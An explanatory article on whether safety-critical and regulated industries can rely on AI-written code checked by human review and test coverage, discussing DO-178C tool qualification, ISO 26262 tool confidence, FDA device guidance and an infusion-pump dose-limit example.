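# Whether Regulated Industries Can Rely on AI-Written Code with Human Review and Test Coverage

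## How regulated industries decide that software can be trusted

Aircraft, cars, medical devices and chemical plants depend on software that can injure people when it fails, so their makers must give regulators, assessors or customers evidence that the software is fit for use. Much of that evidence has long come from engineers reading the code and running tests while recording how much of the code the tests reach. Engineers and researchers disagree about whether review and testing are still enough now that AI systems called large language models also write code.

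"AI-written code" means code that an AI model or agent (a system that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps) has produced and that engineers have then frozen and shipped like any other code. A product that contains a running AI model raises different problems.

A patient-controlled analgesia (PCA) pump infuses a narcotic painkiller into a vein at a slow, steady "basal" rate, and the patient can press a button for an extra dose, called a bolus. Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) developed reference safety models for infusion pumps in response to extensive evidence of safety problems, according to the Generic Infusion Pump Research Project's *The Generic Infusion Pump (GIP)*. The *Open PCA Pump Requirements* (2020) is a public specification from Kansas State University. To prevent overdose, its requirement R5.2.0(5) is that the pump must refuse a bolus that would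 take the total drug infused over a set period past a hard limit, which the hospital pharmacy has loaded in advance. The pump must then issue a warning and drop to a minimal rate that keeps the vein open.

Write D(t) for the volume delivered up to time t, P for the length of the period, V for the volume of one bolus and L for the limit. Leaving aside the trickle of basal drug during the bolus itself, the pump may grant a request at time t only if

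D(t) − D(t − P) + V ≤ L

A competent programmer needs perhaps a dozen lines for this function, and a language model produces them in seconds. In human review, an engineer compares those lines with the requirement and checks whether the period slides forward correctly and whether a refusal also lowers the rate, which is easy to forget. To measure test coverage, the team runs the function with requests below, at and above the limit while a tool records which lines and branches ran.

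Modern infusion pumps can contain 100,000 lines of code or more, according to an FDA page on pump software research whose newest references date from 2014. FDA judged comprehensive system-level testing to be beyond the state of the art for all but the simplest systems. Regulators have therefore never relied only on the finished product's test results, and they also examine how the maker developed the software.

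### The path from requirement to approval

A requirement is a written statement of what the software must do. FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) is still the agency's basic text on the subject (a newer FDA guidance replaces only its sixth section), and it treats accurate and complete requirements as crucial to everything that follows. Aviation has worked out the path in the most detail. Umer (2025), in *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development*, describes how developers first write high-level requirements, which state what the software does, and then break them down into low-level ones that a programmer can implement directly. Design, coding, review and testing follow. For the pump, the steps would look roughly like this:

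| Step | The dose-limit function at that step | What the trace links |
|---|---|---|
| High-level requirement | The pump refuses a bolus that would exceed the limit | The requirement to the hazard behind it, an overdose |
| Low-level requirement | How the pump totals past doses, and what it does if its clock changes | Each detail to the high-level requirement |
| Design | The record of past doses and the connection to the motor | Each design element to a low-level requirement |
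| Code | The dozen lines, under a coding standard | Each piece of code to its low-level requirement |
| Review | A second engineer compares the lines with the requirement | The review record to that version of the code |
| Test | Button presses below, at and above the limit | Each test and its result to a requirement |
| Approval | The authority examines the file | The whole chain, in both directions |

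The right-hand column shows traceability, the recorded links in both directions between each requirement and the code and tests that address it. In the pump specification, the chain starts with the system's goals, one of which is that the patient should not receive a harmful amount of drug. The exception case "Maximum Safe Dose" is linked to that goal, and R5.2.0(5) is linked to the exception case.

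The links between requirements, code and tests have to hold in both directions. Following them forwards reveals requirements that nobody implemented or tested, and following them backwards reveals code that nobody asked for. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, notes that aviation certifiers record such code as a finding even when it works correctly. If a model adds an unrequested convenience feature to the pump, someone must therefore justify it or remove it.

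An authority makes the final decision. In aviation, the developer submits a plan at the start, goes through audits along the way, and finishes with a summary of how the software met its objectives. The maker of an infusion pump sends FDA a file before sale. FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) lists what belongs in the file, from the requirements and design to the test results and known remaining defects. FDA's 2014 guidance on infusion pumps also recommends an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the device is acceptably safe. The top claim might be that the pump does not over-deliver. Supporting arguments then cover each cause of over-delivery and the control against it, with evidence that the control works. The same guidance asks for static analysis of all the pump's software, which is an automatic search of the source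 code for patterns that signal errors.

### Two different checks: verification and validation

Verification means checking that the software meets its requirements, and validation means checking that the requirements describe what is actually needed. Both checks remain in the FDA quality rule, although since February 2026 it has incorporated the international standard ISO 13485 and no longer uses the phrase "design validation".

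A pump that follows its specification can still put a patient over the dose limit. Vašíček, Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Early Validation of High-level System Requirements with Event Calculus and Answer Set Programming*, translated the pump's core requirements by hand into a logical model and used an automated reasoning system to check it for problems. They set a limit of two and a half boluses in four hours and simulated a patient who asks for three. When the requests come at minutes 300, 340 and 380, the pump correctly refuses the third. When they come at minutes 100, 140 and 180, soon after the pump starts at minute 60, the patient exceeds the limit by as much as half a millilitre between minutes 295 and 340.

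The cause is that the specification contains no overdose protection for basal delivery. At minute 180, the four-hour period still includes time before the pump started, when no drug was flowing, so the total is low enough for the pump to allow the third bolus. As the period moves forward, ordinary basal delivery replaces that drug-free time and pushes the total past the limit. The specification's writers confirmed to Vašíček and colleagues that they had left out the protection unintentionally.

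A programmer or language model that implemented R5.2.0(5) perfectly would have built this overdose into the pump. Review against the requirement would have found nothing wrong, and tests written from it would have passed. The same study found a smaller error that verification might well catch. In one part of the document, the alarm for excess flow during a bolus comes after ten seconds, and in another it comes after one minute. If the coder and the tester use different parts, their results will conflict and expose the error, but if both use the same wrong part, the tests will pass.

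After the team added the missing rule, the same search found no overdose, though they caution that this does not prove none is possible.

### How strict, by whom, and how much of the code

The amount of this work a maker must do increases with the software's criticality level, the grade a standard assigns according to the harm a failure could cause. Aviation grades run from A, for software such as flight control whose failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, for software with no effect on safety. Cars and medical software use the opposite order. Automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) run from A to D, with D the most severe, and medical software classes run from A to C, with C the most severe.

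Independence means that whoever checks an item must not be the person who produced it. The flight control company that Umer studied had five to ten developers, a separate group of three to five testing and analysis specialists, and separate quality assurance staff. The FDA page on pump software similarly describes manual code review as one team of engineers going through another team's work. The rule is based on the expectation that a second person will not share the author's blind spot. It fails when several supposedly separate checks share the same mistake, which is called a common-mode error.

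Structural coverage is the share of the code's statements, decisions or conditions that the tests have exercised. If a team tests the dose-limit function only with generous limits, every request succeeds, so the lines that refuse a bolus never run and the coverage tool reports them as untested. Stricter measures require tests in which each decision comes out both true and false. The strictest used in aviation, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests that show the effect of each condition within a decision. Coverage also helps to find code without a purpose, since a line that no requirement-based test reaches may be one that no requirement calls for. However, coverage measures only code that exists, so a pump program that lacks basal overdose protection could still reach 100 per cent.

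Four standards come up throughout the debate. DO-178C is the guidance developers use to show aviation authorities in the United States and Europe that airborne software is safe. ISO 26262 covers the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. IEC 62304 sets out life-cycle processes for medical device software, and the FDA recognises it. IEC 61508 is the general functional safety standard for electronic and programmable control systems, including those in industrial plants.

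Financial supervisors regulate a bank and its controls. They examine whether it manages changes, keeps records and has someone other than the builder check the result. They do not certify its payment or lending programs the way the FDA clears a pump for sale. One example of this approach is SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk. Zietsman summarises it as requiring banks to document, independently validate and continue monitoring their statistical models, with the organisation responsible for the monitoring. For a bank, the issue with AI-written code is therefore whether the bank's controls would satisfy an examiner.

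### Code generators and language models

Engineers in these sectors have shipped automatically generated code for many years. A conventional code generator, such as SCADE KCG, uses fixed rules to turn a formal model of a function into source code. The same model gives the same code every time, and an engineer can trace each line back to an element of the model. On the same research page, FDA says an advantage of deriving software from a model is that once engineers have verified the model, they can prove that the software conforms to it. A maker can also qualify the tool, which means providing evidence that it can be trusted when nobody fully checks its output afterwards. That evidence applies to every later use of the tool in the same setting.

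A language model writes code from a request in ordinary language, one fragment at a time, usually choosing at random among likely continuations. Because of that sampling, as Zietsman observes of AI systems generally, an unchanged model may return different output for identical input. If it is asked twice for the dose-limit function, one version may keep a running total while the other adds up a list of past doses. Both may be right, or one may mishandle a bolus that straddles the start of the period.

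An engineer could often get the same text twice by pinning the model version and turning off sampling. Repeatability alone would not be enough, because no fixed rule that an engineer could inspect would connect a phrase in the request to a line of code. Changing one word in the request could still alter unrelated parts of the program.

This variation arises only when the code is being written. Once engineers freeze it, AI-written code is as repeatable under test as any other. Zietsman's deeper worry, that certifiers cannot verify behaviour by repeating a test, concerns AI systems in operation and does not apply to a frozen dose-limit function. But trust in the tool cannot replace evidence about the code it produces, and the team has to gather that evidence again whenever someone asks the model for a new version. Changes are a known source of defects even without AI. FDA analysed 3,140 medical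 device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 to software failures. In 192 of those, a change made after the first release had introduced the defect, according to the agency's validation guidance.

AI-written code is already common in the wider software industry. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) reports that most developers use AI tools or plan to, and that code from language models is in production, including at major technology companies.

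### Where the positions part

Some hold that a regulated firm can rely on AI-written code if people review it and tests cover it. They can point out that DO-178C, as Umer describes it, sets what developers must achieve but lets them choose how. Others hold that the firm cannot, because review and testing grew up around human authors who understood their code and could explain it. A third group would decide by how critical the software is. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, draw such a line for the loosest practice, "vibe coding", in which a developer accepts a model's code with minimal review. They think it may be adequate for low-criticality consumer software but see no path to certifying it under DO-178C, IEC 61508 or ISO 26262. Most of the dispute is about a harder case, code that engineers have read closely and tested to full coverage.

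Most people agree that a reviewer can spot a wrong comparison in a dozen lines of code. They disagree about whether the same reviewer would catch one in the ten-thousandth line of fluent model-written code. They also disagree about how much a full set of passing tests shows about untested inputs, and whether tests are still an independent check when the same model wrote both the code and the tests. Some would address both testing problems with formal proof, a machine-checked mathematical demonstration that code meets a precise specification. However, proving that the code met the pump document as written would not have prevented the basal overdose. Someone must also be accountable if a function that no employee wrote causes a pump to harm a patient.

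## The case for relying on it

Advocates of AI-written code argue that a regulated firm should judge code by the evidence about it, whoever or whatever wrote it. DO-178C gives this argument considerable support because none of its objectives concerns the programmer's talent. For critical software, the developer must show that the source code complies with its low-level requirements, conforms to the coding standard, traces to a requirement and passes its tests.

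The checks exist because people make mistakes at every stage. Ansys' *Efficient Development of Safe Avionics Software with DO-178C Objectives Using SCADE Suite* (2023), a handbook from the company that sells SCADE, describes many DO-178C activities as ways to detect errors that arise when people translate software from one form to another, such as from design to code. According to the handbook, programmers usually have a limited understanding of the whole system, and ambiguous specifications mislead them so often that code testing takes up a major part of the verification effort. Ansys has a commercial reason to criticize hand coding, but other evidence supports its main point. The software recalls that FDA analysed in the 1990s happened long before language models, and people wrote the pump specification that omitted basal overdose protection.

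Programmers make mistakes, but regulators accept their code once other people have reviewed and tested it. AI models make mistakes too, and advocates see no reason to refuse their code after the same review and tests.

### The rule on tools in DO-178C

Advocates can also point to section 12.2 of DO-178C, which covers software tools that help produce or check airborne software. A companion document, DO-330, sets out how to qualify them. Qualification earns "certification credit", meaning the authority counts the tool's work towards an objective the developer must meet. A tool needs qualification only when it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies the tool's output.

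The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) breaks the rule into steps. The Forum is a joint user group of the American and European bodies that publish DO-178C, and its paper is explanatory and has no official force.

1. If the team does not use the tool to meet any objective, the tool needs no qualification.
2. If the tool could put an error into the software, the team can avoid qualification by verifying the output independently of the tool. The output may be requirements, architecture, source code or executable code.
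3. If the tool could only miss an error, the team can avoid qualification by verifying the output independently and confirming the activity that the tool replaced.
4. In all other cases, the tool needs qualification.

A language model that writes source code falls under step 2, which sets no condition on how the tool works inside, so a model that produces different code on different days gets the same treatment as a generator with fixed rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts this method, set out in section 12.2 and DO-330, as a way to qualify tools in its guidance *AMC 20-115D* (2017), and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a closely matching text.

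If the team does rely on unverified output, it has to work out how much evidence the tool needs. Three criteria describe the damage the tool could do, and the team combines them with the criticality level of the software. The result is one of five tool qualification levels (TQL), with TQL-1 the most demanding. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, sets out the combinations as follows:

| Criterion | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
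|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The output becomes part of the airborne software, and the tool could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2. The tool could miss an error, and the team uses its result to drop or reduce other checks as well | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3. The tool could miss an error, and the team claims credit only for the check that the tool performs | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

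When a team uses an analyser to search source code for arithmetic overflow, criterion 3 applies if the tool replaces only that part of the code review. Criterion 2 applies if the team also uses a clean result to justify skipping some of its tests. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains that criterion 2 is stricter because a main principle of DO-178C is that several verification filters in a row catch more errors, and a tool under criterion 2 removes one of them.

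The work required varies greatly by level, from 14 objectives at TQL-5 to 76 at TQL-1, by the Forum for Aeronautical Software's count. At TQL-5, the user treats the tool as a black box and needs no evidence about how its maker developed it. At TQL-4, the evidence must include requirements for all the tool's functions and some detail of its architecture. At TQL-1, qualifying the tool takes about as much work as certifying the flight software itself.

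### One AI tool at both ends of the scale

Car makers follow similar logic under ISO 26262 and give each use of a tool two ratings. Tool impact is TI2 if a malfunction could introduce an error into safety-related software or fail to detect one, and TI1 otherwise. Tool error detection is the firm's confidence that its process would prevent or catch the malfunction, with TD1 for high, TD2 for medium and TD3 for everything else.

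Together the ratings give a tool confidence level (TCL). A tool rated TI1 is always TCL1. For a tool rated TI2, a detection rating of TD1 gives TCL1, TD2 gives TCL2 and TD3 gives TCL3. A high TCL means that the firm relies heavily on the tool. The firm must qualify the tool at TCL2 and TCL3 but not at TCL1, and the recommended methods become stricter as the ASIL rises. For ASIL D software at TCL3, the standard recommends validating the tool against its own requirements, or developing it to a safety standard, more strongly than citing a good record of past use.

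Suppose a car maker asks a language model for the function that limits motor torque in an electric steering system, so that the driver can always overpower the motor. The software is ASIL D, and the requirement is that the commanded torque T stays within

−T_max ≤ T ≤ T_max

The model could plausibly limit torque only in the positive direction, which would leave the motor free to apply full torque in the negative direction. Because the model could introduce such an error, any firm that uses it this way must rate it TI2.

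In one firm, an engineer who had no part in prompting the model compares every line with the requirement. A colleague writes tests from the requirement, at and beyond both limits, and measures MC/DC while they run. The team also runs a static analyser and tests the function on a bench with a real motor. The missing limit would be visible in a dozen lines of code, and the function would fail at least one test. The firm can reasonably claim TD1, which makes the model a TCL1 tool that needs no qualification.

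In another firm, a developer has an agent write the function and its tests, then merges the code when the tests pass. If the code doesn't handle one direction, the tests may not cover that direction either. Nobody else reviews the code or the tests, so the firm must rate its process TD3, which makes the model a TCL3 tool.

Both firms could have used the same model and prompt, and even received identical code. The contrast would be just as sharp in aviation. For a flight control function at level A, the careful team would not have to qualify the model, while the careless team would have to qualify it at TQL-1 and meet all 76 objectives.

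This is probably the strongest part of the advocates' case. The standards work without a special category for AI authors, because a firm that checks everything does not have to rely on the author. But the firm assigns its own TD1 rating. In doing so, it claims that its reviewers and tests would catch nearly any error the model made, and how well reviewers detect defects is disputed.

### The two older routes for generated code

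Firms that use a conventional code generator can either qualify it and then rely on it, or leave it unqualified and check everything it produces.

SCADE KCG is the standard example of a qualified generator. TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, qualified it at TCL3 for ASIL D car software, according to Embedded Computing. The qualification involved a systematic hazard analysis that identified dozens of failure conditions and assigned dozens of countermeasures to the tool's developer, installer and users. Ansys also offers a kit with the evidence needed for TQL-1 in aviation.

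Pothon explains that the requirements for a qualified code generator must list every rule by which it translates a model into source code. The tool's developers verify that the rules are right, then test whether the generator follows them. After that, the user can claim the DO-178C objectives for checking source code without a fresh review each time. Some work remains, such as measuring the longest running time and confirming that the generator processed every input file. Qualification shows that the content of the model is also in the code, but not that the model is right.

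A language model fails at the start of this process because it has no such rules to list. In *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, Seres (2025), of the avionics tool company Astra Labs, calls DO-330 qualification "currently not feasible" for language models. Frequent model releases make it even harder. Even conventional code generators take so much work to qualify that projects often stay on an old version that is already qualified, according to Taft in *Streamlining Software Development with Certifiable Code Generation*.

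Taft, whose company AdaCore sells a generator called QGen, also describes the route for unqualified generators. By default, the FAA requires the same verification for generated source code as for hand-written code. The Forum gives a more familiar example, the compiler, which turns source code into processor instructions. Projects typically leave it unqualified because their tests of the finished application verify its output.

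| | Qualified generator | Unqualified generator | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A formal model | A formal model | A request in ordinary language |
| Basis for trust | Evidence about the tool | Checks on each output | Checks on each output |
| Review of the source code | Largely unnecessary | As for hand-written code | As for hand-written code |
| After a new version of the tool | Assess the change and requalify as needed | Check the new output | Check the new output |

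Advocates can therefore say that AI-written code needs no new permission and fits a practice the FAA already allows. The comparison is fair under the rules, but the engineering differs. A conventional generator that mishandles a construct tends to do so in the same way each time, so engineers can learn where to look and many users can find the same bug. With a language model, one correct function is much weaker evidence that the next is correct. Reviewers can also compare conventionally generated code with an exact model, whereas for AI-written code they may have only a looser specification in English.

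### What regulators and committees say about AI tools

EASA has applied the same principle to AI. In a paper for the September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific civil aviation chiefs, EASA (2026) wrote that "tools whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification." If an organisation relies on an output in a safety-related activity without that verification, the agency wants the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk.

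This is the closest thing to an endorsement that the advocates have, and it is limited. EASA offered the paper as a contribution to international discussion, not as a rule. The passage covers all AI-based tools that approved organisations use and does not mention code generation. EASA also wrote "may" because it wants a risk-based filter for each domain to determine whether a tool needs qualification. Elsewhere in the paper, in discussing human oversight of AI in general, EASA warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

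EASA's main AI guidance project focuses instead on AI used in aviation operations. In June 2026, the agency published Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper on AI and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it extends the guidance to further techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and to advanced automation that may run without a human user present. The announcement does not mention using AI to write conventional software.

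ISO 22440, a draft international standard on functional safety and AI systems, has an appendix on how to classify and qualify AI tools, according to *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from a June workshop of ELISA, a project that promotes Linux in safety-critical systems. The slides also list an aviation standard on AI, ED-324/ARP6983, with publication planned for the end of 2026. Firms cannot yet certify against the draft appendix, but it suggests that the committee expects them to want AI tools qualified.

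At the same workshop, *AI-Based Tooling* (Charrier, 2026) presented the view of Wind River, an embedded software supplier. Charrier sees value in using AI to draft requirements from existing code and to generate tests. But AI results are probabilistic and do not really fit a qualification process designed for predictable tools, so a human must stay involved until the qualification standard changes. Seres accepts language models as unqualified tools if the firm records which items the AI generated and whether anyone has reviewed them. Without that record, a team could not show later that it had verified everything the AI wrote.

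### The argument that FDA will clear such devices

Medical device practitioners make the case more boldly. Innolitics' *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (2026) argues that no code is compliant in itself, even if an engineer types it by hand, and that compliance comes from the evidence around the code, such as requirements, risk controls and test results. It disagrees with regulatory consultants who consider a vibe-coded program inherently incompatible with clearance.

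The article supports this with precedents. FDA has cleared command-line programs with no screen for the clinician, and software libraries made only for use inside other companies' apps. For two decades, the industry treated a strict sequence of phases as the only acceptable way to develop device software. Then a 2012 industry guidance document, which FDA recognises, showed how short, repeated development cycles could produce the evidence that IEC 62304 requires.

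These cases are good evidence that FDA is flexible about the form of the software and the order of the work. They are weaker evidence about how it treats AI-written code, because Innolitics presents none of the devices it names as an example of such code. The article also reports that 963 of the 2,589 software devices FDA has cleared since 2016 are AI-enabled, but that figure counts products that contain an AI model, whether or not AI wrote their code.

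It recommends "wrapping" a prototype. In its hypothetical example, cardiologists have used a language model to write a program that looks for early signs of heart failure in readings from a wearable heart monitor. The program works on their test data but has no error handling or documentation. Engineers write down what it must do and analyse the hazards, then surround the program with code that rejects bad input, handles crashes and checks that results fall within expected bounds. They replace insecure third-party libraries, then test the whole system and link every requirement to a risk control and a passing test.

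A wrapper of this kind handles crashes and absurd values well, but it is much less useful against wrong answers that look normal. If the pump's dose-limit function counted past boluses over the wrong period, it could approve a bolus that should be refused, and a bounds check would let it through because its size and timing were normal. To catch the error, the wrapper would have to add up the past doses itself, so engineers would have to write the function a second time.

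Innolitics's working rules are stricter than the wrapper suggests. The company does not consider generated code finished until someone has reviewed the change against acceptance criteria and signed it off, and it limits the length and complexity of functions in advance. These rules are close to the aviation rule. Innolitics has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since it sells the conversion of such prototypes, advice on FDA submissions and a "Guaranteed Clearance" service.

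### The price of full verification

Every version of the case for relying on AI-written code requires full verification, which is the expensive part of the work. Ansys puts verification, including testing, at up to 80 per cent of the development budget for high-integrity software. The figure is an upper bound from a vendor that markets cost savings, but it shows that using AI only to write code may save little of the budget.

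Let c be the share of the budget that goes on coding, s the fraction of that cost the AI removes, v the share that goes on verification, and g the proportion by which verification grows because the code is harder to check. The net saving, as a share of the original budget, is

N = s·c − g·v

If v is 0.8 and coding takes, for illustration, a tenth of the budget, an AI that made coding free (s = 1) would save the firm 10 per cent. A one-eighth increase in verification effort would cancel that saving, since 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.1. If the AI only halved the cost of coding, a one-sixteenth increase would be enough.

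Such an increase is easy to imagine. Innolitics, an advocate, warns of agents that return more than a thousand changed lines where one would have done, and reviewers have to read them all. The team also has to check the code again each time it is regenerated. Pothon points out that a firm with a qualified generator can do much of this work once, during qualification, rather than for every software version. Taft says that developers of a flight computer at Collins Aerospace save thousands of hours of testing, verification and certification by using QGen. That is a vendor's claim, but a team with AI-written code would still have to do that kind of work.

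Advocates reasonably reply that machines can do part of the checking. Pothon describes how a firm may use a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one. The firm must show that the checker covers the required objectives and works under suitable conditions, that one mistake could not affect both tools, and that the unqualified tool cannot interfere with the checker. A conventional analyser, probably qualified at TQL-5, could therefore take over checking AI-written code against the coding standard. Small functions and strict size limits would also keep the remaining human review manageable.

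Using AI for the checks as well would save more. Seres, whose company sells such a product, claims that continuous AI checks of the engineering data offset the cost of the extra review. In the illustrative budget, cutting verification by an eighth would save as much as making coding free, so firms have a strong incentive to try AI checks. But an AI system that checks code is also a tool under section 12.2. Most of the saving disappears if people repeat its checks, and if they rely on its results instead, the tool needs qualification at TQL-5, or up to TQL-4 if they also drop other checks. TQL-5 does not require evidence about how the tool was built, so qualification is easier than for a code generator, but the firm would still have to show that the AI checker works reliably in the setting where it will be used.

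## The case against relying on it

Opponents of relying on AI-written code argue that review and testing supply only part of the evidence needed to justify it. The rest comes from a disciplined process in which people who understand the system decide how each part should work and record why. If nobody did that during development, inspecting the finished program cannot make up for it.

FDA's validation guidance partly supports the case against relying on AI-written code. In it, FDA tells manufacturers to focus on preventing defects rather than trying to "test quality into" existing code. Because a program takes different paths for different inputs, a defect can stay hidden long after the product goes on sale. FDA therefore considers testing necessary but usually not enough by itself to show that software is fit for its intended use. It recommends combining tests with other verification techniques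 and "a structured and documented development process".

FDA's guidance does not rule out combining code review with testing, but the agency also wants a documented process, partly because software staff change jobs so often. An engineer who alters a program may have had no part in writing it, and needs accurate documentation to alter it safely. When AI writes the code, nobody on the team wrote it, so everyone needs that documentation from the start.

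Regulators already accept software the device maker did not write, such as an off-the-shelf program built into a device, but FDA expects the maker to assess whether the outside developer's activities were adequate and to decide what further work is necessary. When a language model writes the code, there is no outside team whose plans, reviews and defect records the maker could assess, so the maker has to produce these itself.

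### The argument inside DO-178C

DO-178C lists objectives for developers to meet but seldom explains why meeting them should make software safe. In *Explicate ’78*, a NASA report for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018) wrote out the missing argument as an assurance case. They kept to DO-178C's wording and speculated as little as possible about the reasons behind it.

The main claim is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety for its criticality level. At levels D and C, two sub-claims support it directly:

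- The high-level requirements are a satisfactory refinement of the system requirements given to the software.
- The executable code is a satisfactory refinement of the high-level requirements.

Both sub-claims are about correctness, but the main claim is about safety. Holloway and Graydon point out that inferring safety from correctness depends on a separate safety process outside DO-178C, which must put everything needed for safety into the requirements. Developers must also report to that process any "derived" requirements, which are those they add themselves that do not come directly from the level above.

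Alongside the main argument, Holloway and Graydon give a confidence argument, which offers reasons to believe the evidence. At level D it has five parts: planning, a check that the verification was adequate, configuration management (control of versions and changes), quality assurance, and liaison with the certification authority. Level C adds the refinement of high-level requirements into low-level ones and then into source code. Level B adds independence and stricter coverage, and all the differences between levels A and B are in the confidence argument.

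The whole case also assumes that the project's documents are unambiguous, complete, verifiable, consistent, modifiable and traceable, but DO-178C does not consistently require developers to demonstrate these qualities. For example, none of its objectives directly requires proof that the requirements are complete.

Holloway and Graydon's assurance case does not require a human to write the code. They left out almost all the activities that DO-178C describes, because an applicant may propose others. That helps advocates of AI-written code, so opponents have to show that such code weakens a particular part of the assurance case.

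| Part of the case | What it depends on | What AI-written code changes |
|---|---|---|
| The code satisfies the requirements | Review, analysis and tests | Very little, since the team checks the same things |
| Correct software is also safe | Developers report every derived requirement | The model may settle a design question without anyone noticing |
| Each refinement step is sound (level C and above) | Developers write code from low-level requirements | The team may write the requirements afterwards to fit the code |
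| Configuration management | Control of versions and changes | Little for frozen code, but regenerating a module is a change |
| The documents are complete and modifiable | Someone knows what belongs in them | Nobody may know why the code is as it is |

Derived requirements are probably the weakest point. Suppose the pump's dose-limit requirement does not cover what happens when a nurse sets the clock back an hour. Recent doses then have future timestamps. A programmer who notices the gap should write a derived requirement and send it to the safety team. A language model may instead write code that ignores doses with future timestamps, which looks like sensible handling of bad data. The pump then leaves the last hour of boluses out of its total and can allow an overdose.

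Tests might not expose the choice. If the model puts the check into the same condition that discards old doses, one old dose and one recent dose will run every statement and produce both outcomes of the decision. Only MC/DC would require a test with a dose dated in the future. A careful reviewer could also catch the choice by asking which requirement the check serves. Human programmers also make choices like this without flagging them, but they can stop and ask the safety team, and the team can question them later.

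### The test against MISRA coding rules

DO-178C also requires source code to follow a coding standard, which bans risky constructions in a programming language. Language models did badly at this in 2025. For *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, Umer (2025) gave one prompt to the free web versions of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, Meta AI and Copilot. The prompt asked for C++ code that implemented popular checksum algorithms, which detect corrupted data, and fully complied with MISRA C++, a coding standard from the car industry. Umer then checked the code with the static analyser PC-lint Plus.

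None of the five programs complied, although each had only 52 to 69 lines. The analyser found 13 violations for DeepSeek, 18 for ChatGPT, 25 for Copilot, 32 for Gemini and 67 for Meta AI. DeepSeek's program had the fewest violations but did not compile. The most common violation, with 44 of the 155, was an implicit conversion between signed and unsigned numbers, which can change a value without warning.

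The totals exaggerate the problem in places. Twelve of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from a single line of example data, and only one breach of a mandatory rule was in the checksum algorithms themselves. ChatGPT corrected that breach when Umer pointed it out. A single prompt to each model also doesn't show how much the results would vary.

The models Umer tested are now old. Jones, in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, describes a 2026 paper that reports five implementations of a 23,000-line specification, in five programming languages. Jones concludes that the question of correctness has moved from the code to the specification. The 2026 work did not measure MISRA compliance, but rule violations were not the opponents' best evidence, because a static analyser finds them mechanically and a firm can have the model fix them until none remain. Umer concluded that the code needed thorough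 manual review or a compliance check, which the advocates already accept.

### Lost design intent

A team loses design intent, the purpose behind a choice in the code, when the code works but nobody recorded why it was written that way. Missing intent is much harder to find than a broken rule. Pradeep (2026), who works for the testing vendor BotGauge AI, calls the result "shadow code" in *When the Code Your AI Wrote Fails a Patient*. Pradeep argues that a developer who accepts a generated function becomes its author in name but often understands only part of its behaviour.

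Suppose the pump's AI-written code reads the stored dose total twice and uses the larger value, though no requirement mentions this. Later, an engineer cleaning up the code removes the second reading, and every test still passes. The second reading may have been a pointless pattern from the model's training data. Or it may have protected against reading the total while another part of the program was halfway through updating it. In that case, the pump will now occasionally read too low a total and allow too much drug. If the design record had included the reason for the second reading, the engineer would have known whether it was safe to remove.

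This kind of mistake matters because most of the software recalls that the FDA analysed in the 1990s came from changes made after release. Aviation's rules offer some protection, since a certifier could ask which requirement the second reading serves. The team never had a reason for it and would then have to work one out.

In *An LLM generated C compiler*, Jones examined a compiler written by a language model and found that at least one of its optimisations does nothing in basic tests, although the compiler contains code that supposedly performs it. Jones notes that discovering this takes a very different skill from writing the optimisation. The developers released the source code but not the prompts, which Jones suspects contained detailed instructions from someone who knew a great deal about compilers. If so, much of the intent behind the program is in text that its users cannot read.

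People also lose design intent, as happened with DO-178C. The committee that wrote it broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed but agreed little on the specific reasons. Holloway and Graydon often found no stated reason why a set of objectives was sufficient, and they concluded that such reasons are "difficult, perhaps often impossible, to discern after the fact". Aviation has still relied on the guidance, so a document can be useful even when the reasons behind it are missing. But if experts could not agree on the reasons for their own document, a team has little hope of recovering the intent behind thousands of lines that none of its members wrote.

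### The documents that IEC 61508 requires

Opponents have made the point about records most bluntly for IEC 61508. In July 2025, Les Chambers suggested on the System Safety mailing list, a forum for safety engineers, that language models would inevitably replace procedural code (ordinary step-by-step program code) in safety-critical systems. Ladkin (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, replied that standards govern such code and that, as far as he knew, none of them provides for procedural code from a language model. Asked whether a model's code could satisfy them, he wrote, "the quick answer is 'no'". Code must meet more than 50 documentation requirements to conform to Part 3 of IEC 61508, which covers software. Ladkin argued that a model might hallucinate that it had met them all, but no human would take the claim seriously. He said the same applied, with the necessary changes, to DO-178C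 and ISO 26262.

In a message to the same list, *Software Safety Requirements according to IEC 61508*, Peter Bernard Ladkin (2016) mentioned being on the Maintenance Team for IEC 61508. Another contributor, Ellims (2025), added in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the documents can be a legal matter in the car industry, because United Nations regulations on brakes require makers to show licensing bodies specific work products that correspond closely to those in ISO 26262.

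Ladkin's reply is a convincing argument against a language model working alone, but a much weaker one against a firm whose engineers write the 50 documents themselves and use a model only for the code. A standard does not forbid a technique just because it makes no provision for it, and the DO-178C rule on unqualified tools already gives such a firm a way to do this.

Chambers did not contest the point about documents. In *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), he predicted that requirements specifications, traceability analysis and safety cases would become obsolete. He supported this with a long answer from Google's Gemini about cars that run a language model while driving, but those cars raise a different problem from frozen code.

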